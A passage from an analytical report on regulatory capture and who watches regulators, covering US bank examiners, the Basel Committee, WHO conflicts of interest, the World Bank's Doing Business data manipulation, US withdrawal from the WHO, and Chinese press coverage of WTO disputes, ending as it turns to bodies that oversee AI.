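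Having many outlets protects less well against pressure that costs the regulator no money. A regulator can refuse interviews or exclude a reporter from its meetings, as the International Maritime Organization did for two years after critical coverage. This threat may be worse from a central body, which may be the only source of news on its subject, because a reporter shut out of one committee in a network can go to another. Rules that give accredited journalists a right to attend meetings would help more here than having more newspapers.

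### From politicians to regulators

The last of the five links between a body's prominence and its good conduct, that officials respond to attention, is the best supported. Leaver's electricity commissioners and Carpenter's drug reviewers matter most here because they are regulators and responded without first losing an election. But they responded to whoever was complaining, which for the electricity commissions usually meant the company. This is much better evidence that publicity influences officials than that it tends to favour the public.

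The evidence for punishment as a check comes mainly from studies of elected politicians. Muckraking changed votes in Congress, and the scandal experiments suggest that one reason may be that angry readers come to care more about an issue. How far this applies to regulators depends on whether politicians pass the pressure on to them. A legislature can rewrite an agency's mandate, cut its budget or question its head in public. It will do so only if the issue is worth its time, and Besley and Coate pointed out that regulation is one issue among many. An international agency answers to many governments, so public anger in one country may achieve very little.

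There is less evidence on whether outsiders notice what a regulator does and judge it correctly. The scandal experiments test neither step, because participants were given a story in which somebody had already found the misconduct and explained why it was wrong. On noticing, Campante and Do found that newspapers wrote more about governments close to their readers, but this finding concerns distance rather than how much authority a government holds.

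None of these researchers compared one central regulator with several dispersed ones. They could get closer to that comparison by studying regulators that differ in prominence but oversee the same firms, such as America's federal and state bank supervisors.

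## Have obscure regulators been captured more often than prominent ones?

Under American law, federal and state supervisors take turns examining many of the same banks, so researchers can compare how each treats them. This comparison is fairer than a count of known scandals, but it doesn't isolate the effect of prominence, because federal and state supervisors also differ in other ways.

### Two supervisors, one bank

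A bank in the United States can choose a state or a national charter, which partly determines who supervises it. A lenient supervisor may therefore attract risky banks. In 2007, for example, the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the federal Office of Thrift Supervision after its previous regulators became more critical of its lending. This makes it misleading to compare different banks under different supervisors.

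*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares the ratings that state and federal examiners give the same state-chartered banks, all in good condition. Since the mid-1990s, state examiners have alternated at these banks with examiners from the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, usually every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. The schedule doesn't depend on whether a bank's finances are improving or getting worse, so over many banks and years both groups should see equally healthy banks. If federal examiners still give the same banks worse ratings, the difference must come from the examiners.

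Banks could distort the comparison by tidying their books before a federal visit, and the researchers found some signs of this in the two preceding quarters. But tidying would make federal ratings more favorable, so the real difference may be larger than the one they measured.

Examiners rate banks from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62 per cent of the downgrades, including 69 per cent of the serious ones, to a rating of 3 or worse, but only 45 per cent of the upgrades. The gap was widest in management ratings, where examiners have the most discretion. Under federal examiners, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital, but their lending did not grow more slowly.

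State leniency may have harmed banks. More banks failed where the gap between federal and state ratings was larger. A bank whose past gap was one standard deviation larger was also about 40 per cent more likely to get into severe trouble later. These results are less certain than the ratings gap itself, because lenient supervisors were not assigned to states at random.

### Was it capture?

Agarwal and colleagues tested several explanations for the leniency and found the most support for the idea that state supervisors wanted to protect the local economy. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal supervisors was about 50 per cent larger. Resources also mattered, since states that spent more of their budgets on training, or employed more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard.

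Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found little sign of capture. A state's leniency had no clear relationship with how many of its officials had been convicted of corruption, or with how it ranked for its laws on integrity in government. Fewer examiners moved into finance in lenient states, the opposite of what would be expected if examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. The abstract of the published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) reports no support for self-interest as an explanation, although an early draft from 2012 said capture could explain some of the differences between states.

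These are rather weak tests. A state with corrupt officials can still have an honest banking department, and a bank can win over its supervisor by legal means, which lead to no convictions. State supervisors were also especially lenient towards large banks. That might be capture, since large banks pay higher fees and can more easily switch to another regulator. But large banks also employ more people and are harder to understand, which could explain the leniency equally well without capture.

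State regulators, for their part, complained that two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve System, one of the supervisors the draft's findings favored. *Sumit Agarwal*, an article about the draft, notes the two researchers' affiliation.

None of these studies tested the effect of visibility. The nearest measure is the integrity ranking, which covers freedom of information laws but combines them with rules on gifts, campaign finance and whistleblowers. The Federal Reserve is better known than a state banking department, but supervisors at both levels keep their ratings confidential, so press scrutiny of those ratings is unlikely to explain why federal examiners were stricter.

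The gap was smaller for banks whose shares traded publicly, which hints that outside information helps. Share prices and bond ratings may have made these banks' problems harder to overlook. Another possible reason is that privately held banks tend to have local owners, whom state supervisors might want to protect. Either way, the result concerns the visibility of banks, not regulators.

The study supports a better argument for a central supervisor, one that doesn't depend on publicity. Before the rotation began, federal and state supervisors both oversaw these banks in every period. Once they took turns, the banks' ratings improved relative to those of similar banks outside the scheme, which suggests that sharing oversight with a lenient supervisor had weakened it. A distant supervisor cares less about any one town's jobs, much as Blanchard and Shleifer argued about Russia's central government.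 But distance doesn't guarantee strictness. Countrywide expected the Office of Thrift Supervision, also a federal agency, to be more lenient.

### How large banks shaped Basel II

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is the usual example of a little-known network that industry captured. Central bankers and supervisors from a group of rich countries founded it in 1974. It meets four times a year in private and publishes no minutes. Its standards have no legal force of their own, but more than 100 countries have put them into law.

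The most important standards set how much capital a bank needs. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, and it absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Under the first Basel accord, of 1988, a bank that lent $100 million to a company needed $8 million of capital, while a bank that bought $100 million of its own government's bonds needed none. Banks complained that these categories were crude, but also learned to exploit them by choosing the riskiest loans in each. In 1999 the Committee proposed a replacement, Basel II, which was meant to at least maintain the total amount of capital in the system.

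Basel II let the largest banks estimate the risk of their loans with their own models. One official study expected these banks' capital requirements to fall by between 7 and 27 per cent, while those of banks without such models would rise by nearly 2 per cent. In *Why Basel II Failed and Why Any Basel III is Doomed*, Lall (2009) attributes this to capture and traces how it happened.

In 1997 the Institute of International Finance, a lobby group for the world's largest banks, began pressing for the use of banks' own models. A former chairman of the Committee had helped to found the Institute. Regulators were sceptical at first, and their first draft contained only a few paragraphs on the idea. In 2000 a working group of the Committee began developing it informally with the Institute, and the second draft, in January 2001, set it out in detail. Small American banks and the central banks of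 India and China objected to that draft, but by then the Committee had done years of work. When five developing countries protested at a private meeting in 2002, its chairman accused them of trying to "derail the whole process".

The rules for securitised loans, which banks bundle and sell to investors, changed in a similar way. In the 1999 draft, a bank holding $100 million of the top-rated bundles needed $1.6 million of capital. After lobbying by the firms that traded them, the final accord required only $560,000 from banks using the advanced approach. Such securities were central to the losses in 2007 and 2008.

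Lall's case comes closer than most to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The Committee's own aims provide a definition of the public interest, the final rules moved away from those aims, and the industry clearly intended this. It is hardest to prove that lobbying caused the change. Regulators may have sincerely come to believe that the models were better, although it is suspicious that they continued to trust similar models for trading losses after these had failed badly in 1998. One former member told Lall that "in good times, it's hard to go against the banks".

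### How often did the banks win?

Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture?*, studied the same negotiations using archives and interviews, and reached a different conclusion. Bank lobbyists had unprecedented access to the Committee but often failed to gain influence. When they did have influence, it sometimes made the rules stricter. In a doctoral thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation*, Young (2010) found that the success of a lobbying campaign depended strongly on whether businesses disagreed among themselves, and that no single advantage was enough for a campaign to succeed.

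The political scientist Roman Goldbach counted whose proposals ended up in Basel II:

| | Adopted | Rejected | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | 28 | 17 | 62% |
| US regulators | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| Transnational banks | 17 | 26 | 40% |

A captured committee would be unlikely to reject most of what the banks asked for, but the count gives every proposal the same weight. Permission to use their own models may have been worth more to the banks than their 26 defeats combined. Large banks could therefore have lost many of the arguments and still won the most valuable one, so Lall and Young can both be right.

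Goldbach also qualifies Lall's claim that latecomers have little chance. The Committee decides by unanimity, so people who learn of a proposal late can still stop it if they raise enough alarm at home and their own regulator refuses to agree. This is an advantage of a network for watchdogs, because they need to persuade only one member, but banks have the same advantage.

Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2022), in *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, examined how regulators used this power. The Committee keeps its members' positions secret, but Risk.net, a specialist news service, had reported many of them from leaks. The researchers used these reports and other records to work out where regulators from the leading countries had stood on 30 issues in Basel II and its successor, Basel III. They then compared these positions with what each country's largest bank had said in public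 consultations.

Regulators never opposed a proposal unless their largest bank did too. But in 83 of the 119 cases where the bank opposed a proposal, the regulator did not. Regulators were much more likely to side with the bank when it disliked a proposal more than its foreign rivals did. They opposed the proposal in 28 of those 36 cases, compared with only 8 of the 83 cases where the largest banks everywhere disliked it equally.

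This looks more like governments protecting their own firms from foreign competition than like obedience to banks, though capture may still be part of it. Smaller banks' views made no difference to regulators, even where those banks together held more of the market, and regulators who had worked at large banks were the most inclined to side with them. The Committee weakened or delayed 11 of the 30 proposals.

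### Did the financial crisis change anything?

After 2008 the Committee was no longer obscure, at least to politicians. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, demanded new capital rules in September 2009 and endorsed the result, Basel III, in November 2010.

Lall (2014) argues in *The Distributional Consequences of International Finance* that large banks got their way again with Basel III. In July 2009, months before the first draft, the Institute of International Finance asked the Basel Committee to keep any changes within the framework of Basel II. The Committee continued to let banks use their own risk models. Smaller lenders objected to this in April 2010, by which time the proposals ran to more than 120 pages. The Institute also warned that higher capital requirements would reduce economic output by 3.1 per cent, about eight times the Committee's estimate. The minimum for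 the best-quality capital rose from 2 to 4.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets, which Lall says was less than half what large banks had held before the crisis. Federal Reserve economists had suggested that the biggest banks hold up to 7 per cent in additional capital, and the Committee settled on less than half that.

But 4.5 per cent is more than double the old minimum, and under Basel III banks need a further 2.5 per cent to pay dividends freely. Commain (2022) points out that the reform included demanding new requirements that the industry had strongly opposed, as well as important concessions. The rules became stricter when the public was paying attention, though not as strict as critics wanted. It is hard to credit publicity with the improvement, because the crisis had also shown regulators that the old rules didn't work, and they might have tightened them without press attention.

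Attention might also have brought new people into the debate. In *Who Mobilizes?*, Pagliari and Young (2012) counted who wrote letters responding to 146 consultations on financial rules. American regulators held most of these consultations, but the count also included the Basel Committee's.

| Share of letters | Before September 2008 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 91.6% | 84.9% |
| NGOs | 2.3% | 8.8% |
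| Trade unions | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Consumer groups | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Research institutions | 4.4% | 3.3% |

NGOs' share of the letters almost quadrupled, but business still sent about six in seven, even after the worst financial crisis in decades. Consumer groups' share fell, although they may have written more letters in total.

The mix of businesses changed too. The firms that a rule would directly regulate sent about 43 per cent of all letters before the crisis and 38 per cent after it, while companies outside finance sent more than before. Pagliari and Young warn that manufacturers often side with the banks, even though bank failures had hurt them, because they rely on banks for credit and worry that stricter rules will make it more expensive. Financial lobbyists encourage this worry. Derivatives dealers, for example, said that American reforms could cost other companies as much as $1 trillion.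 A regulator who hears the same complaint from banks, farmers and carmakers may find it more convincing than one from banks alone.

These letters also arrive after a regulator has published a draft, which Lall thinks is often too late. A record of who wrote them therefore gives little evidence of whom the regulator had already consulted.

### The World Health Organization in 2009

The WHO was already well known when its director-general, Margaret Chan, declared an influenza pandemic on 11 June 2009. Many governments bought large stocks of vaccines and antiviral drugs. The pandemic was milder than they had feared, and critics asked who had gained from the alarm.

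A year later, Cohen and Carter's *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (2010), an investigation in the medical journal *BMJ*, reported that key scientists who advised the WHO on preparing for a pandemic had done paid work for companies that stood to profit from the advice, and that the WHO had never publicly disclosed this. An editorial in the same journal, *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, said that the person who wrote the WHO's 2004 guidance on antiviral drugs was receiving money at the time from Roche, which made the antiviral Tamiflu. According to AFP's *WHO slammed for handling of flu pandemic* (2010), the WHO had apparently broken its own rules on disclosure. It was also keeping secret the membership of the emergency committee that had advised Chan on declaring the pandemic.

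On the day the investigation came out, a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, made up of legislators from its member countries, approved its own report criticizing the handling of the pandemic for wasting public money, according to CIDRAP's *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions*. Chan replied that "at no time, not for one second, did commercial interests enter my decision-making", as Mara (2010) reported in *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*.

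The WHO had by then asked a committee of outside experts to review its response. The experts reported in May 2011 that they had found no evidence of wrongdoing, and that no critic had produced direct evidence of commercial influence on the WHO's decisions. But they criticised the WHO's procedures for handling conflicts of interest and its secrecy in not naming the members of the emergency committee until the pandemic was over.

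This falls well short of proving capture. Cohen and Carter showed that companies had an opportunity to influence the guidance but, as Medical Xpress (2010) noted, offered no direct evidence that the payments changed it. Officials with no industry ties might also have recommended stockpiling drugs, since they would expect far more blame for being unprepared than for overspending. Cihon and colleagues therefore go beyond the evidence when they describe the episode as undue corporate influence.

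The WHO was already famous when it issued the guidance in 2004, but no one exposed the experts' conflicts of interest then, even though most of them were open about their industry ties elsewhere. Reporters exposed the conflicts six years later, after the pandemic had made the guidance matter to the public. After their reports, the WHO faced parliamentary criticism and an outside review, and it eventually named its advisers. An obscure standards committee with the same conflicts might never have had to answer for them.

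### Why counting scandals doesn't work

A count of known capture cases would be a biased way to compare prominent and obscure regulators. A case becomes known only if somebody finds it, and people look harder at prominent bodies.

Counting scandals can make obscure regulators look safer than they are if outsiders expose a smaller share of their cases. Suppose firms have captured 10 of 100 prominent regulators and outsiders expose 60 per cent of those cases, which makes 6 scandals. If firms have also captured 30 of 100 obscure regulators but outsiders expose only 10 per cent of those cases, that makes 3. The obscure regulators would have half as many scandals even though firms had captured three times as many of them.

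The number of scandals among obscure regulators is the number captured multiplied by the chance of exposure, so a count of scandals alone cannot show how many were captured. Three scandals could mean that firms captured 30 regulators and outsiders exposed 10 per cent of them, or that firms captured 5 and outsiders exposed 60 per cent. A defender of central bodies would therefore be mistaken to assume, from the scandals alone, that for each one found in an obscure network nine more remain undiscovered.

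If publicity deters capture, a count of scandals becomes even less useful. Suppose better news coverage doubles the chance that a capture is exposed, and firms respond by attempting half as many. The number of scandals stays the same, even though the coverage has prevented half the captures. Prominent regulators probably also attract more false accusations, which would make them look worse than they are.

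The cases in this section have the same problem. Researchers closely studied how the Basel Committee wrote its rules partly because a financial crisis followed. If the rules had favoured banks just as much but no crisis had followed, there would probably be far fewer studies of them. The Committee is also not typical of obscure regulators. The public may not know it, but specialist reporters cover it, and scholars have searched its archives and interviewed its members. Few people have done that for the committees that set standards for lifts or food packaging.

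Even the leaked positions depend on what reporters noticed. When Haselmann and colleagues found no record of a regulator's view on an issue, they counted the regulator as not opposing it. They would therefore misclassify a regulator who blocked a proposal without anyone leaking it.

### What would settle it

The study of bank examiners avoids this problem because supervisors recorded a rating at every routine examination, whether or not anything went wrong. Researchers could do something similar for standard-setting bodies by randomly sampling decisions from both famous and obscure bodies before knowing which decisions had caused trouble. For each decision, they would compare the first draft with the final rule and with what the industry had wanted. They would need access to minutes and correspondence, which secretive bodies might agree to release after ten or twenty years. They would also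 need an independent test of whether the final rule was good, since the industry is sometimes right.

Another approach is to estimate how many captures go undetected. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method could be applied to regulators. Suppose that reporters and auditors separately investigate the same group of regulators. The reporters find 12 captured regulators and the auditors find 10, with 4 on both lists. The reporters found 4 of the auditors' 10, or 40 per cent. If they found the same share of all captured regulators, there are about 30 in total. Repeating this for prominent and obscure regulators would give a separate estimated rate of capture for each group. The estimate would be too low if the auditors took their leads from newspapers, because the two lists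 would then overlap more than they would by chance.

Neither method would show that attention prevents capture, since prominent bodies differ from obscure ones in other ways, such as their budgets. To test that, researchers need a case where attention changes but the regulator stays the same. The closure of a newspaper in a state capital might be one. If a state agency became more lenient afterwards, while a federal agency overseeing the same firms did not, the loss of scrutiny would be a plausible cause. An agency that publishes its decisions would be a better subject than a bank supervisor, whose ratings reporters can't see. Researchers would also have to rule out the local economy as the cause, because a recession can close a newspaper, and Agarwal and colleagues found that hard times also make state supervisors more lenient.

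## Do rival governments act as watchdogs over international bodies?

A large government can afford to watch an international body for decades, whereas newspapers close and campaign groups run out of money. The government also has a reason to watch if the body might favour a rival country.

### When a rival will speak up

Governments have several advantages over reporters. They employ specialists who can follow a technical argument, and some have intelligence services that can check what another country has told the body. Those on the governing board receive papers that outsiders never see and can question its head in person. If the international car-seat committee weakened its test in a way that only one country's manufacturers could exploit, a reporter might take years to notice, but manufacturers in a rival country would start losing sales within months. They would complain to their government,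 which has a crash-test laboratory and a delegate on the committee.

But a rival government has this motive only when a favour hurts it. If manufacturers everywhere want the test run at 45 kilometres an hour, no government gains by objecting. Haselmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Basel Committee, where regulators mostly opposed proposals that put their own country's largest bank at a disadvantage. Rival governments therefore offer little protection against an industry that is powerful in all of their countries.

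Governments also trade favours. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a developing country rose by 59 per cent on average while the country held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. A government that can buy votes can presumably also pay other governments to keep quiet, though this is much harder to measure.

A rival's accusation may be weak evidence of bias, because the rival might have made it even if the decision had been fair. Suppose 20 per cent of a body's decisions unfairly favour country A. Its rival, B, protests at 90 per cent of the unfair decisions but also at 60 per cent of the fair ones. When B protests, the chance that the decision was unfair is only 27 per cent. If a neutral country protests at half of the unfair decisions and 5 per cent of the fair ones, its protest raises the chance to 71 per cent. B's silence is quite reassuring, since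 it lowers the chance to 6 per cent. B can make its protests more convincing by publishing evidence that others can check, but it may be unwilling to if the evidence came from spies.

### Control without votes

Rival governments also find it hard to monitor international bodies because powerful states can get their way without using their votes. The political scientist Randall Stone argued in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) that international organisations run on two sets of rules. Formal rules give smaller members a real say in ordinary business, while informal rules let the most powerful state override the usual procedures when it cares enough about the outcome. Smaller members accept this because they want the powerful state to stay, and it could manage without the organisation more easily than they could. Stone's evidence from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) suggests that the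 United States intervened to get easier loan conditions for countries that mattered to it, and otherwise left the staff largely alone.

If Stone is right, a rival government that reads only the minutes and voting records will miss much of the influence. His theory also suggests that when a government threatens to leave an organisation, officials can become eager to please that government, even if it made the threat because it wanted the organisation to be more independent.

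### How China stayed in 78th place

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report, one of the Bank's most visible products, ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. According to the Center for Global Development's *The Data Manipulation Scandal*, the report made front pages around the world, Narendra Modi campaigned for re-election on India's rising score, and the Bank used the index to set conditions or measure results for $15 billion of loans. Governments therefore had good reason to lobby over their ranks.

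In 2017 the Bank was asking its members for more capital, and China was worried about how the Bank would recalculate ownership shares. Senior Chinese officials repeatedly told Bank leaders that China's rank of 78th did not reflect its reforms. The draft of the next report ranked China 85th.

The Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out what happened next. Its lawyers searched about five million documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, describe three attempts to raise China's rank after a manager had approved the report for printing:

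- Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked staff to add Hong Kong's data to China's. This would have lifted China to 70th, but the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled it out for political reasons.
- Staff considered using only the better of the two Chinese cities in the survey, Beijing and Shanghai. But the same change would have helped other countries as well.
- A small group looked for individual answers that they could plausibly revise. They gave China more credit for a law on secured loans and changed two other answers, on starting a business and paying taxes.

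The last attempt raised China's score by nearly a point and put it back in 78th place.

Staff altered the 2020 edition too. Jordan was about to be named the most improved country when Simeon Djankov, a founder of the index, told staff to find a way to move it out of first place. They added points to Saudi Arabia's score, which put it ahead of Jordan. One of the changes also altered the data, but not the rank, of the United Arab Emirates, which had a similar tax system. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice on its business climate, so a good result would make the advice look effective. Djankov also had staff withhold credit for three reforms in Azerbaijan, whose government he distrusted, and the country dropped off the list of top improvers.

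### Who raised the alarm?

Bank employees exposed the changes. In January 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the political motives of staff had tainted the index. He was mainly concerned about Chile, whose rank had swung because of changes in method. Georgieva denied the charge. A few days later Romer said he had seen no sign of manipulation, and he resigned within two weeks of the interview. The matter rested until June 2020, when members of the *Doing Business* team reported irregularities, according to the World Bank's *Data Integrity in Production Process of the Doing Business Report Assurance Review*.

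They had taken more than two years to report the change to China's data. Many told Machen and colleagues that they feared retaliation from Djankov, and they did not approach senior managers until he had left. Some were on short-term contracts and could have lost the right to live in the United States along with their jobs.

Outside researchers could see from the published scores that changes in method had moved Chile and India up or down. But the Bank did not release the individual answers behind the scores, so outsiders could not have noticed that staff had changed their minds about a Chinese law on loans.

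The United States was better placed than any other government to notice the changes. It is the World Bank's largest shareholder, has a seat on the board and by custom chooses the president. Yet nothing in the investigators' account suggests that the United States or any other rival of China discovered the changes. When the findings came out in September 2021, the US Treasury said it was analysing them, according to *World Bank kills business climate report after ethics probe* (2021).

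According to the Center for Global Development, Bloomberg reported that David Malpass, the American nominee who became president of the World Bank in 2019, had planned changes in method that would lower China's rank. If this is accurate, rivalry led to pressure in the opposite direction rather than to exposure. The United States also had little reason to check whether Saudi Arabia, its partner, had been favoured.

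### A dispute along the lines of alliances

Georgieva, who was running the IMF by 2021, rejected the findings about her. She said she had asked staff to check the data but never to change what it showed. Shanta Devarajan, the senior director who oversaw the index, agreed that she had only asked for China's figures to be verified. Two former chief economists of the Bank, Nicholas Stern and Joseph Stiglitz, thought the changes were legitimate judgement calls.

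Two earlier reviews make that hard to accept. The Bank's own research managers had concluded in December 2020 that neither the method nor any new information justified the changes. Nine of the 15 staff whom the Bank's auditors interviewed said they had felt pressure to manipulate data, and eight of the nine had complied. WilmerHale did not find that Georgieva had told anyone to falsify a number. But staff did manipulate the ranking. After the report was finished, they singled out one country and tried one method after another until its rank improved.

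It is less clear that China captured the Bank. Machen and colleagues explicitly did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct, since many governments lobbied about their ranks. Officials at the Bank were anxious about the capital increase and seem to have acted on their own initiative. A powerful member can evidently get a favour through ordinary complaints, which leaves little for a rival government to expose.

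Many people reacted according to their alliances. Sixteen African finance ministers endorsed Georgieva. The Center for Global Development predicted that European governments would protect her to keep their customary right to choose the head of the IMF. In October 2021 the IMF's board decided that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly, and in 2024 it gave her a second term.

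The Bank ended the index on 16 September 2021, the day it published the investigation. This removed the temptation to manipulate the ranking, but also a source of information many governments had used. A successor, *Business Ready*, started in 2024 with no overall ranking.

### The World Health Organization and China

After Covid-19 appeared, the United States loudly accused the World Health Organization (WHO) of deferring to China, a US rival. The WHO had already faced claims that industry influenced its response to the 2009 influenza pandemic.

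The American position changed quickly. On 24 January 2020 President Trump publicly thanked China for its efforts and transparency, nine days after signing a trade agreement with it. By mid-April he had suspended funding for the WHO and accused it of helping China cover up the outbreak. In a letter in May he gave the WHO 30 days to commit to major improvements and claimed that it had ignored reports about the virus in the *Lancet* in December 2019. The journal replied that it had published no such reports.

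A much broader group of countries obtained an independent review. More than 130 sponsored a resolution at the World Health Assembly that month, and members adopted it by consensus. Australia had been one of the first to call for an inquiry, and in the week the resolution was adopted, China imposed tariffs of about 80 per cent on Australian barley. China said the barley was being sold too cheaply, but many Australians saw the tariffs as punishment. The risk of retaliation may discourage smaller countries from acting as watchdogs.

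The review panel, led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, reported in May 2021. It thought the WHO could have declared an international emergency on 22 January 2020, eight days before it did. It also found that Chinese authorities could have acted more forcefully in January and that most other governments then wasted February. It blamed much of the delay on international rules that left the WHO dependent on governments for information. The panel recommended giving the WHO the power to investigate outbreaks at short notice.

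The panel did not conclude that China controlled the WHO, and other evidence is mixed. In June 2020 the Associated Press obtained recordings in which WHO officials complained privately that China was withholding data, while the organisation praised China in public. A captured organisation might praise a government in this way, but so might an independent one that can't compel the government to share data. The search for the origin of the virus is better explained by the WHO's dependence on China for data than by capture. When a joint study by the WHO and China described a laboratory leak as "extremely unlikely" in 2021, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that every hypothesis remained open and asked for more data. A WHO expert group reported in 2025 that China still had not supplied information it had requested.

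### More independent, or only weaker?

The United States left the WHO on 22 January 2026. In *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), the US health department (HHS) cited the WHO's handling of the pandemic, its failure to reform, and its lack of independence from member states' "inappropriate political influence". The WHO (2026) replied that it had quickly shared what it knew and had always been impartial.

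The United States' withdrawal from the WHO is legally unfinished. The WHO's constitution has no procedure for leaving, although the United States reserved the right to do so when it joined in 1948. The WHO says the country must pay the roughly $280 million it owes before the withdrawal is complete. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly decided to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if the debt remains unpaid, according to Geneva Solutions.

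*美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*, an article by 林 (2026) on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, reports the extent of the damage to the WHO. The organization cut its two-year budget from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, reduced the number of departments at its headquarters from 76 to 34, and has lost 2,371 of the 9,401 staff it had at the start of 2025, or about a quarter.

The WHO has arguably become more independent. In 2022 its members agreed to raise their compulsory dues in stages until these cover half of the core budget. Members decide collectively how the WHO can spend dues, whereas donors often tie voluntary gifts to particular projects. But this reform followed reviewers' recommendations and years of negotiation among members, so the American withdrawal did not cause it.

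The US withdrawal reduced the WHO's dependence on one government. According to HHS's *US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*, the United States had been paying about $111 million a year in dues and $570 million in voluntary contributions, so more than four-fifths of the US money was voluntary. The WHO now has less reason to please Washington, but it relies more on its remaining donors and so has more reason to please them.

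China is one of them, and it now pays the WHO more in dues than any other state. Sassmannshausen (2026), in *China Confirms Song Li’s WHO Leadership Bid*, puts its total contribution for 2025 and 2026 at $320 million by August, the fourth-largest of any donor. Most of this is dues, so China has less say over how the WHO spends it than one might expect from the total. In May 2025, China also promised an extra $500 million over five years, but 17 months later 林 found no record of any payment.

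In October 2026 China nominated a health official, Song Li, to succeed Tedros as director-general of the WHO. She is one of seven announced candidates, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *China nominates health official to lead WHO* (2026), and members will vote in May 2027. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law, told Sassmannshausen that he doubted there was much appetite for a Chinese director-general. Chinese nationals lead only one UN organisation, down from as many as four. China has therefore not taken over the WHO, but the United States, which has the strongest motive to object if China tried, has given up its seat.

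### What the Chinese public reads

Rival governments could also put pressure on each other through public opinion. If an international body finds that a country has broken the rules, that country's citizens may want their government to comply, but only if they hear about the finding.

Chung (2025), in *Strategic Censorship*, examined how 116 Chinese newspapers covered 66 disputes at the World Trade Organization between 2002 and 2020. China had brought 21 of the disputes and was the accused in the other 45. The table gives the share of cases that a newspaper covered, on average:

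| Other party | China brought the complaint | China was the accused |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 33% | 39% |
| Any other member | 43% | 28% |

Newspapers reported American accusations fairly often but were more likely to leave out accusations from elsewhere. The gap widened after Chung controlled for the year, the industry and other features of each dispute. In newspapers run by the Communist Party, the predicted chance of coverage for a dispute with a country other than the United States was 88 per cent when China complained and 44 per cent when it was accused. For disputes with the United States, it was around 80 per cent in both cases.

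Chung's explanation is that readers can dismiss an accusation from a hostile country as politics, while one from a neutral country might make them wonder whether their government had broken the rules. Editors might simply find the United States more newsworthy. But the evidence points to government control, because the pattern was stronger in party newspapers than in commercial ones and American newspapers showed nothing similar.

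An experiment with 1,656 Chinese adults gives the explanation limited support. People who read that the United States had sued China rated free trade and international institutions just under 0.2 points lower on a seven-point scale than people who read that China had sued the United States. When the other party was the European Union, the effect was about half as large and not statistically significant, but the difference between the American and European results was not significant either.

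The study concerns accusations against China, not against the WTO, but it suggests a serious problem with rivals as watchdogs. The accusations most likely to reach the Chinese public come from rivals, whom it is least likely to believe. Accusations from a neutral country would be more persuasive but may not reach the public.

### What a useful rival needs

A rival government has to be a member of an international body to act as its watchdog. On 31 December 2019, Taiwan emailed the WHO about the pneumonia cases in Wuhan. An American official has since said that the WHO ignored a warning, while the WHO maintains that Taiwan asked for information and did not mention spread between people. Taiwan had the motive and expertise to watch China closely, but it is not a WHO member, and since 2017 it has been unable to attend the World Health Assembly even as an observer.

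The United States is now in a similar position by choice, having recalled its staff and left the WHO's committees and governing bodies. In August 2026 a new committee of member states met for the first time to oversee how countries carry out the International Health Regulations, the rules on reporting outbreaks. Campaigners had warned beforehand that its draft terms of reference would weaken members' control over the WHO's staff (Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar, 2026, *Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee Risks Compromising States Parties' Oversight*). A government worried about the WHO's accountability might have fought for stronger terms, but the United States had rejected the amendments that created the committee.

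Membership is of little use without access to evidence. Member governments had seats on the World Bank's board while staff were changing China's answers, but this did not help them notice. Machen and colleagues recommended regular outside audits. They also suggested keeping draft rankings within the team until they were final and giving researchers the underlying data after each report came out. Governments could then check whether anyone else had lobbied for a better rank, but would see the evidence too late to lobby for one themselves.

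Finally, a rival government has to prefer repairing the body to leaving it. A threat to leave may win reforms while the government might still stay, but once it has left, the other members have less reason to listen to it. AFP's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026) reports that when the WHO's executive board met two weeks after the American exit, only Israel commented on it.

Leaving the WHO need not be permanent. When seven Soviet-bloc countries tried to quit in 1949 and 1950, the WHO listed them as inactive members and let them return a few years later for a fraction of what they owed, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's*. Meanwhile, the remaining members are negotiating an annex to the WHO's Pandemic Agreement that is meant to speed up the sharing of dangerous pathogens. The United States blamed the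 WHO for obstructing the sharing of critical information about Covid-19, but it will have no vote on the annex if it stays away.

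## Who watches the bodies that oversee AI now?

Few regulators have as much power over AI companies as the EU AI Office. It is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, under the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Other bodies that influence the rules for AI have weaker powers or none, and some are almost unknown outside the industry.

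### Five bodies

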